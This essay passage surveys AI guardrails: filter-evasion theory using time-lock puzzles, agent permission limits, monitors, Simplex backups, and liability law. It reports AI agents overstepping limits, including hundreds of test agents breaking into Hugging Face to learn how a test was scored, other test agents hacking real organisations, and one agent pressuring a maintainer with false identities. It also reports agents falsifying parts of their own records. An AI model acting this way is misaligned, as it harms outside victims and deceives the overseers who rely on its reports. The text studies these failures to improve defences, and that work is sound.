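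Amer and colleagues showed that a perfect guard is impossible when no algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter may also be unable to recognise a harmful request because it has less computing time than the model it protects.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a locked message that is quick to create but slow to open. Opening it takes a long series of calculations that each depend on the one before, so extra computers don't help much. Suppose a request contains hidden instructions locked in this way. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the instructions, but the filter doesn't have time to open it. The filter also can't distinguish the request from an ordinary one, because that would take more computing time than it has. If it blocks such requests, it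 has to block harmless ones about as often.

This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have good reasons to believe but have not proved.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter cannot examine the model's weights or internal calculations.
- Harmless requests are varied enough for a disguised one to blend in.
- The model opens the puzzle and follows what it finds.

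Ball and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that if a filter were as powerful as the model, people could use the filter instead, and someone would then have to make the filter safe. This argument is less convincing for a filter trained only to sort requests, which might be powerful but unable to replace a chatbot. But developers want filters to be cheap, so the assumption usually fits what they build.

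The last assumption is the least realistic. The researchers built a model to make the proof work and acknowledge that its behavior may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a seemingly contrived flaw in programs on the Ethereum network to steal over $60 million.

Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter that checks the model's answers can fail when harm is hard to recognise, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They accept that such a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a difficult case is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

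These theorems show that outside filters cannot make every possible model safe, but not that any commercial model has this weakness, or how many real attacks a filter would miss. A filter that catches most attackers can still be worth having, even if a sufficiently skilled attacker can always get through.

The third assumption suggests that developers could improve their filters by looking inside the model as well as at its text. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal calculations, so the proof about requests does not cover it. If a model had to unlock hidden instructions before following them, those calculations might reveal what it had found, though nobody has shown that a probe would reliably detect this.

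### Models that run without filters

The input classifier, output classifier and account review all run on computers that the developer controls. Anyone who downloads published weights can run the model without those checks, and can also undo much of its refusal training by training it further on harmful examples.

Bengio and colleagues report that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. A filter on a closed model may therefore only delay access to a dangerous ability, unless developers of open models also keep that ability out of their models. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could also run it without filters.

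Developers of open models can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, although it may also remove useful knowledge. Websites that host models can take down versions modified for harmful purposes. This will stop many casual users, but not someone who already has a copy.

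## Limits on what an AI agent can do

Harmful text usually does damage only after somebody reads it and acts on it, so a filter can block it or a sceptical reader can reject it first. An AI agent acts directly, and once it has sent a payment or deleted a database, blocking the message that reports the action doesn't undo it.

### How actions differ from words

An agent may also produce an unacceptable result through a series of steps that each look harmless, as Koch (2026) points out in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*. Suppose an assistant opens a customer list to answer a question and later emails a supplier a summary of its work. A company might allow both actions, but together they can leak the list. Checking each action separately would miss this, so checks have to take account of what the agent has already read.

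Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives less protection than one might expect when the model acts as an agent. Koch cites research in which safe behaviour in text did not reliably carry over to tool use, and another study in which no agent scored above 60% for safety. In a third study, checks on each step cut harmful tool use under attack by 65% on average, and the agents also completed about 10% more of their harmless tasks. Much of this recent work has yet to be confirmed, so Koch treats it as an indication of what helps.

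Actions still have one advantage over text, which is that a plain rule can often name the forbidden ones exactly.

### The main kinds of limit

Koch uses the example of a purchasing agent that searches suppliers' catalogues, compares quotes and drafts orders. The company can start with least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. If the agent's account cannot open staff medical records, no instruction hidden in a supplier's quote can make it send them to anyone. Limiting access also makes later rules simpler. A list of approved suppliers is much easier to enforce on an agent that has only purchasing tools than on one that can run any program.

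Developers often restrict what an agent can reach by running it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that may have no internet connection. This protects outsiders even from actions that nobody thought to forbid. But most agents need something from outside, such as software to install, so the isolation also depends on the security of every service that supplies it.

Caps, like the refund limits in the online shop, limit how much damage an agent can do or how fast it can do it. A cap on speed also gives people time to react. If a faulty agent deletes ten records a second and an operator takes 15 minutes to stop it, the company loses 9,000 records. With a cap of 20 deletions a minute, it loses 300.

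A company can require an agent to get a person's approval before taking some steps. In Koch's example, the agent needs approval for any purchase above €5,000. People who see too many requests stop reading them, so the company should require approval only for steps that are costly or hard to undo.

The designer also has to choose a safe fallback for when a check fails or nobody answers. The purchasing agent can leave its order as a draft, which harms no one. Stopping is riskier for an agent halfway through moving a customer database, because some records may be in neither the old system nor the new one. That agent should copy all the records and check the copy before it deletes any of them.

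A monitor watches the agent's whole run and can stop it, so it can respond to patterns that no single rule covers. A capable agent might notice the monitor and change its behaviour. Lu and Bengio therefore suggest sending copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel to a monitor that the agent cannot contact or alter. They also suggest reporting the monitor's findings by a separate route.

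Some requirements don't suit any of these mechanisms. Koch recommends live enforcement when the rule is precise, the system has the relevant facts before the action, and a mistake would be hard to undo. A rule that only approved suppliers may receive orders meets these conditions, but a requirement that supplier rankings be fair does not and needs audits and human review instead.

### A simple backup for a controller nobody can verify

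Engineers who build physical machines have a well-developed method, called the Simplex architecture, for using a controller they cannot verify. *S3A* (2012) summarizes it as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists pacemakers and advanced aircraft electronics among its uses.

A Simplex system has a capable controller that may contain unknown faults, a simple backup controller, and a switch that selects which one runs the system. Engineers have to verify both the backup controller and the switch.

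The hard part is deciding when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit, from recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. A cart moving at full speed one metre from a wall has not hit anything, so its state is admissible. But the brakes can no longer save it, so its state is not recoverable. The switch has to act before the system leaves the recoverable region:

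1. The capable controller proposes an action.
2. The switch works out where the system could be by the next check.
3. If the backup could still recover from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If it might not, the backup takes over immediately.
5. Once the system is safe and stable, the switch can return control to the capable controller.

Suppose the cart is travelling towards the wall at 10 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is speed and *b* is braking strength, or 10 metres. The switch checks the cart every tenth of a second, and the capable controller can accelerate it by up to 2 metres per second every second. By the next check, the cart could have moved 1.01 metres and reached 10.2 metres per second, and it would then need 10.4 metres to stop. The backup therefore has to take over if the wall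 is less than about 11.4 metres away.

This protection depends on how accurately engineers estimate the cart's braking strength. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the backup can recover. If a wet floor halves the braking strength, a cart that starts braking 11.4 metres from the wall will hit it at about 6.6 metres per second. Engineers could assume that the floor is always wet, but the backup would then take over nearly 22 metres from the wall, and most of its interventions on dry days would be unnecessary.

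The backup and the switch also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that if a fault in the operating system crashes either of them, the system is no longer guaranteed to be safe. The design in *S3A* reduces this danger by running them on a separate processor.

A backup can be very limited and still do its job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

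Software agents have no exact equivalent of a stopping distance. The closest thing to a recoverable state is one that somebody can restore. For example, a switch could let an agent edit files freely while a recent backup exists, and pause it if backups fail. But nobody can reliably take back an email, so the switch would have to act before the agent sends it.

### When the guard needs AI too

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this approach to AI and ask where the guard gets its information. For example, a drone may have to stay inside a fixed block of airspace. The guard can get the drone's position from ordinary navigation equipment, and ordinary guidance software can turn the drone back. Engineers can verify such a guard by conventional methods, even if AI flies the drone.

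A self-driving car is harder to guard this way. If the guard uses the same AI-built picture of the road as the main system, both will miss any pedestrian who is missing from that picture. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted where she was going. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had the same problem.

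A simple emergency brake that does not use AI is easier to verify, but it may brake hard for something harmless, such as a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing an idea from nuclear power, where a limitation system steps in before the plant needs an emergency shutdown. A car could have a main AI system, a second AI system that looks only for danger and preferably has its own sensors, and a simple emergency brake. Engineers would rely on the brake for safety and on the second AI system to make hard braking rare. They could also change the task, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it needs AI much less to see the road.

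Robots controlled by language models need safeguards against bad plans as well as bad movements. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two gates. A decision gate examines the plan and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate limits the robot's movements, and every command must pass through it before reaching the motors. Both are needed because a collision guard cannot recognize when handing someone a knife would be dangerous, and a model that can recognize this may be too slow to prevent a collision.

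In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop, still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues would let it slow down and put the pan somewhere further away if the action gate could keep it one metre from the child, instead of the usual 0.3 metres.

They argue for this design using examples rather than an experiment. They acknowledge that if the decision gate's model was trained on data similar to that of the robot's own model, both may make the same mistakes. This matters less for the action gate, which can enforce limits on distance and speed without a language model.

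### A predictor that does not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a different check for plans that no simple rule can judge. It is part of Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Lu and Bengio describe how the system's Predictor would work alongside an agent.

Suppose the agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Ordinary software then compares these estimates with limits people have set. It can allow the installation, require more checks or human approval, or block it and use a safer fallback.

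One feature of the Predictor's training is meant to make it more trustworthy than other language models: developers reward it for estimating what the evidence supports, whatever effects its predictions later have. A system rewarded for the effects of its forecasts might learn to influence people or events. Lu and Bengio argue that their method removes this incentive.

The second feature is that the training data keep claims separate from facts. If a company says its product is safe, the data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe. This should make the Predictor less likely to adopt the biases and goals of the people whose writing it learns from.

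The proposal makes several demanding assumptions:

- The Predictor can estimate rare harms accurately. If the limit is a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, it has to distinguish that from one in 1,000, perhaps with very few past examples.
- People have told it which harms to look for. If they ask only about interrupted services, they may not learn that a patch exposes private data.
- The agent cannot act without the check.
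- Training really does produce a system with no goals of its own.

An agent that keeps revising a rejected plan may eventually get a harmful one approved, so the surrounding software should stop the agent after a few rejections.

Lu and Bengio present a design without test results, so they have not shown that these assumptions hold. They recommend combining the Predictor with independent controls, which would still offer some protection if the Predictor's estimates were wrong.

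### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It relied mainly on isolating the agents, which had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately.

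Both forms of isolation failed. The agents shared a service that supplied software packages, and it had flaws that nobody knew about. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators worked for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI.

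The test's design contributed to the incident, because many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

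People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
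| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of the package service | They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, unaware of its own role |
| July 19 | Another security alert | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

Monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the main attack of July 11 to 13, but nobody ended the test. Axios reported this failure in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI accepted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although its technical report says only that they "could have".

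A few protections partly worked. One agent obtained the login details of a Hugging Face machine, but the company's permissions stopped it from reading wider lists and secrets. Other agents gained much broader access. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part, but individual refusals offer little protection in a group this large, because even if 99% of 1,200 agents refused, 12 would still take part.

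OpenAI later tested some of the protections it had left out. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products made a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. The company also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, but had not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim probably benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on June 27.

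The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

### Incidents with simpler causes

Anthropic later disclosed three incidents from cybersecurity tests run by an outside company. As Lu and Bengio recount, the agents were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. The agents treated real systems as part of the exercise and broke into three organisations, whose own access controls were weak or missing.

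A human mistake had left the agents without isolation, and their instructions did not limit where they could search. The models' own judgement gave uneven protection. An older model continued after concluding that its target was probably real, while a newer one reached the same conclusion and stopped. Anthropic found the incidents only when it looked back through its records, so no monitor had stopped them as they happened.

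The gym-booking agent is a useful comparison because it was doing an ordinary errand for an ordinary user. The booking service didn't check who was allowed to cancel a reservation, and the agent had no rule requiring it to ask before cancelling anything. Its user noticed what it had done immediately, but too late to help the person who had been first on the waitlist.

In a fourth case, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately removed limits on agents to measure their full abilities. It gave them internet access and had the developer's cybersecurity filters switched off. One agent submitted harmful code to a real software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge to accept it. The agent continued even after someone identified the code as harmful. The evaluators detected and contained the activity only after the agent contacted real people.

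### Limits made by people who also err

These cases support the argument for external limits. Hundreds of agents joined an attack, although some had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. The older Claude model continued even after concluding that the target was real. A working barrier would have protected the victims whatever the agents concluded.

But the people responsible for the barriers had made mistakes or forgotten to build them. OpenAI let agents that were supposed to be separate share a vulnerable service. Someone left Anthropic's test machines connected to the internet. The booking company omitted a basic check.

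This is a difficulty for the claim that a guardrail still works when the design is wrong. The claim is strongest when the guardrail has a narrow job, like a relief valve. OpenAI's barrier instead depended on a large program with many functions besides keeping agents apart. That does not explain Anthropic's case, since blocking an internet connection is fairly simple, but the block needed to be tested. If someone had tried to open a public web page from inside the machine before each run, they would probably have found the error. The booking service needed only one precise rule, which its programmers could have tested with two accounts.

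The incidents cannot show how often such limits fail, because successful barriers are seldom reported. Three of the four cases also come from tests of hacking ability, where agents had been told to attack something. The fourth, the gym case, comes from everyday use. OpenAI also stresses that its test lacked safeguards that its customers have.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package service from the affected research environment and locked away the weights of the models involved. Staff reported by July 23 that they had stopped all work using that family of models, but on July 29 they found one more version still running. The company is now building tools that can find and stop every run of a given type.

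OpenAI has also begun to rebuild the isolation around its models. High-risk code from a model has to run inside a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the wider group of computers. The company is restricting or replacing the services that agents share, and it is using its own models to search for weaknesses in the barriers. If the two sets of network controls are independent, an unknown flaw in one should no longer be enough to let an agent out.

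Chain-of-thought monitoring is now compulsory for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, it is also compulsory for every other use of tools. These monitors depend partly on the accuracy of the agents' records. In about 7% of the records they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts, which is a good reason to collect a separate record that agents cannot change.

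OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is now on letting the activity continue, whereas on June 27 it was on stopping it. But a large group of agents can do a lot in an hour. During the attack, they exchanged an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for when staff do not respond, and eventually for all severe cases.

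OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and then asking for help or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack authority. The first change addresses one of the causes, since many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. The evidence for all these measures so far comes from OpenAI, and METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover the planned fixes.

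## Who is legally bound to provide protection

OpenAI chose most of those changes itself. The law can also oblige a company to protect people, either by making it pay when its product hurts someone or by requiring protective measures before the product goes on sale. For AI, the United States has relied mainly on the first method, while the European Union uses both.

### Crashes that a carmaker could foresee

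In February 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when it crashed head-on and the steering column struck his head. The car had a solid steering shaft that ran from just ahead of the front tyres to a point directly in front of the driver. Larsen claimed that the shaft had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash.

General Motors replied that it had no duty to make a car safe to crash in. In its view, the intended use of a car did not include collisions, even if the company could foresee them. A trial judge agreed, as another federal appeals court had in a similar case in 1966.

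In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit rejected this defence. The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. They concluded that collisions "with or without fault of the user" were foreseeable and statistically inevitable, so a carmaker had to take reasonable care to limit the resulting injuries.

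The judges limited this duty. A carmaker does not have to build a car that is accident-proof or fool-proof, or one that floats. A court decides whether a danger is unreasonable by weighing the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. The maker also pays only for the injury that the bad design added. If a crash causes $1 million of injury and would have caused $200,000 in a reasonably designed car, the maker owes $800,000.

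General Motors also argued that safety standards should come from the government under a 1966 federal law. The Eighth Circuit pointed out that under the same law, a company can meet a federal standard and still be liable for negligence. The court was deciding only whether Larsen's case could go ahead, so it did not find that the Corvair was defective. Other courts adopted the principle. The California Supreme Court held that carmakers must treat accidents as reasonably foreseeable, and the court that issued the 1966 decision overruled it in 1977.

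### A safer design before a warning

In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised product law in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under section 2, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, its design, or poor instructions and warnings. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

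The Institute's commentary adds that a warning does not excuse leaving out a reasonable safer design. Suppose a paper shredder has an opening wide enough for a child's fingers, and a narrower opening would cost a dollar more and shred paper just as well. A label telling parents to keep children away would not excuse the wide opening. This rule is close to ISO's order of preference for machinery, though a court applies the rule after someone has been hurt.

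The *Restatement* is influential, but it is not law, and states differ. In California, where many of the chatbot lawsuits are, an injured person can argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The person can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This second route can help people suing an AI company, because the company knows far more about the product's design than they do.

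The *Restatement* defines a product mainly as a tangible object, but includes other things when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible objects. Courts therefore now face the question of whether a chatbot is a product.

### The European Union's two laws

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt. Its strictest safety requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that serve as safety components in machinery or medical devices. As Coglianese and Crum note in their study of AI regulation, Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to run a "continuous iterative process" of risk management throughout the system's life.

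The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Under the Act, such misuse can also result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The provider must then reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training.

Suppose a provider sells a system that scores job applications so that a manager can decide which to read first. A busy manager might reject everyone who scores below 50 without reading their applications. The provider could start by removing the scores and showing only which requirements each applicant appears to meet. It could then block each rejection until someone has opened the application, and finally explain in the manual why managers should read it. Managers can easily get around the second measure by opening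 applications without reading them, so the provider should also check how people use the system after its release.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk, so Article 9 may not apply to it. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

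A company that breaks the AI Act may have to pay a fine, but the fine does not compensate the victim. Compensation is the purpose of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Several of its provisions bear directly on guardrails:

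- Software counts as a product, including AI that runs on the maker's own servers. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity does not.
- Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. According to the Directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children.
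- A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.
- A maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.
- A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, but the victim's own fault can.

The Directive also makes it easier for victims to prove that a product was defective. If a company has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes a defect, although the company can rebut this. A breach of Article 9 could trigger that presumption, but because of the postponement, victims cannot rely on such a breach until nearly a year after the Directive starts to apply.

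It is less clear how the Directive applies to a chatbot's bad advice. Its preamble excludes information as such, so a publisher is not liable under it for a mistake in an e-book. A court will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the chatbot's software or just bad information.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025, which left about 15 months to pass it. The deadline matters to victims because, under general EU law, a person cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and a victim who still suffers a loss because of the delay may be able to claim damages from the state.

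### Is a chatbot a product?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida in 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself, and the suit claimed he did so after becoming obsessed with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

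In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. A missing age check could therefore be a design defect, but a claim that a chatbot expressed a harmful idea would be harder to bring under product law. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

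The ruling was an early decision by a trial judge, so other courts do not have to follow it. In January 2026 the parties, including Google, which Garcia had also sued, told the court that they had agreed to settle. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They accuse the company of selling a defective product that gave their son instructions for suicide, and of failing to warn parents about known dangers.

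Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused Adam's death and attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company argues that he broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm. It also cites a term against relying on ChatGPT's output as a sole source of factual information.

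OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that he had asked people around him for help and felt ignored. It accuses the family of quoting selectively from his conversations. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the full logs are sealed. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the company's response "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

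If a court reasons as the Eighth Circuit did, calling this "misuse" will not be enough to defeat the claim. The court will mainly ask whether OpenAI could foresee such conversations and whether a reasonable change would have made them safer. The ban in OpenAI's terms suggests that the company had foreseen them. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent came out after Adam's death, so it does not by itself show what the company knew beforehand.

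OpenAI's argument about causation may be stronger. The family has to show that the design contributed to the death, and a history of suicidal thoughts makes this harder to prove. That history does not rule out causation, because a product can be more dangerous to someone already vulnerable. In California, a victim's own fault can reduce the damages without defeating the claim.

Thubron reports that OpenAI made several changes because of the lawsuit, including stopping ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. In California, a family suing under strict liability does not have to prove carelessness and can generally use a maker's later changes as evidence that a safer design was possible. The family would still have to show that the safer design would have helped in this case.

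### Where the cases stand

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that Raine and similar cases be coordinated. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that they would pause until a trial judge was assigned. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one court handle questions the cases share, such as what OpenAI knew about the model, but it does not indicate that the claims are right.

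The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. The misuse defence looks weaker in that case because the mother was not the one using the chatbot.

Another lawsuit is directly about a missing guardrail. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT wrote a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication and encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died two days after her last dose. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. The allegations are unproven.

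Her parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. They argue that the company "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". This is an argument for a reasonable alternative design, but the comparison with copyright is limited because software can check an answer against a protected text, whereas judging medical advice often requires facts about the patient.

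A broad ban would also block useful answers. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, so a ban that wrongly blocked answers for 1% of them would affect more than 3 million people. A narrower rule against writing schedules for stopping prescription drugs would block far fewer useful answers and still cover what the family describes. The court may have to decide whether OpenAI should have thought of that rule before the death.

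### Should the maker pay for every misuse?

The cases so far concern whether a product was defective. In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, Wentworth goes further, arguing that the maker should be liable for misuse generally, including deliberate misuse. He gives three reasons. Some users will always misuse a widely available product, whatever penalties they face. Liability, unlike a ban, lets a company keep selling a product whose benefits exceed the harm. The law should usually place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which for a mass-market product is normally the maker.

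The third step responds to a theorem named after the economist Ronald Coase. According to the theorem, if people could bargain at no cost, efficiency would not depend on who was liable. For example, a railway liable for crop fires could pay the farmer to plant something less flammable. Real bargaining is expensive, especially between a company and millions of users, so it is better to assign liability to the right party from the start.

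The table compares three rules for a product that causes $10 million of harm. A $2 million guardrail would reduce the harm to $1 million. In this example, victims always sue successfully when the maker is liable.

| Rule | Maker's cost without the guardrail | Maker's cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Users bear all the losses | $0 | $2 million |
| Maker pays if it lacked a reasonable protection | $10 million | $2 million |
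| Maker pays for all harm | $10 million | $3 million |

Either form of liability gives the maker a reason to add the guardrail. Under Wentworth's rule, the maker also gains by preventing the last $1 million in losses, perhaps with a measure no judge would have thought to require. Victims bear that loss under the middle rule, so the maker has less reason to look for further measures.

Wentworth's main historical example is workers' compensation, which requires American employers to pay fixed amounts for injuries at work, usually regardless of fault. After it was introduced, companies began to add safety devices, and accident rates fell. Machinery and working conditions were also changing, so liability may not explain the whole decline. The system excluded wilful misconduct, which a critic in the comments sarcastically called "a remarkable exception".

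That critic argued that errors and malice need different rules. One change to a product can save all its users from constantly being careful. Suppose a product is used a billion times, and avoiding an error takes one extra second of care each time. That adds up to about 278,000 hours, worth $5.6 million at $20 an hour, and some people would still make the error. A $1 million design change that prevents the error costs a tenth of a cent per use.

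This calculation reverses when the user is malicious. A user can avoid acting maliciously at no expense, while the maker has to guard against an opponent who adapts. The critic would therefore hold the person who ordered a faked report liable for it. Another commenter thought the victim could often take the cheapest precaution, because locking an heirloom in a vault costs less than inventing a backpack that cannot carry stolen goods.

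Wentworth answered that the maker should pay the victim first and then be able to sue the wrongdoer. This would matter mainly when the wrongdoer causes far more damage than they could repay, as in a mass shooting. Under his rule, gun sellers would have to find out who their customers were and insure the public against them.

His argument is strongest for ordinary errors and for harm to bystanders, who did not choose the product. The critic's is strongest for general tools that work the same way for good and bad uses, particularly when the wrongdoer is known and can pay. AI falls between these cases. The critic assumed that a maker cannot react to an attacker after designing the product, which is true once a model's weights are published. But a company that runs its own model can update a filter, close an account or restrict a dangerous ability to vetted users, so it can limit malicious use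 more easily than a backpack maker can.

Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on a guardrail that prevented the attack, although society would gain far more than the guardrail cost. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers may not cover a trillion dollars either. For harms of that size, the case for requiring the protection in advance is stronger.

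### Fixed rules or continuous management

A legislature that requires protection in advance has to decide how precisely to describe it. Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to guardrails, and argue against relying mainly on them because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for a regulator to know where the guardrails should go. For example, a ban on using race as an input may not prevent discrimination, because a model can learn much the same pattern from postcodes.

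They prefer what they call a leash, or management-based regulation. A company would have to identify how its system could cause harm, choose measures to prevent it, monitor the results and revise its plan. Regulators or outside auditors would check the work. Article 9 is largely a rule of this kind.

Coglianese and Crum cite research linking similar rules in other fields to lower toxic pollution in some American states and fewer foodborne illnesses. However, a factory can measure its emissions, while a chatbot's developer may not learn that a conversation led to a death. Coglianese and Crum also warn that companies may produce plans purely for show, so they want audits. Wentworth similarly complains about doctors who order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits.

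Car safety is the best evidence for fixed rules. NHTSA's requirements have saved many lives, and a carmaker could not satisfy a seat-belt rule with only a plan for considering seat belts. But crash forces are much more predictable than the uses of a chatbot. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed performance tests for narrow uses such as AI-assisted brakes, and think a rule might require a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves.

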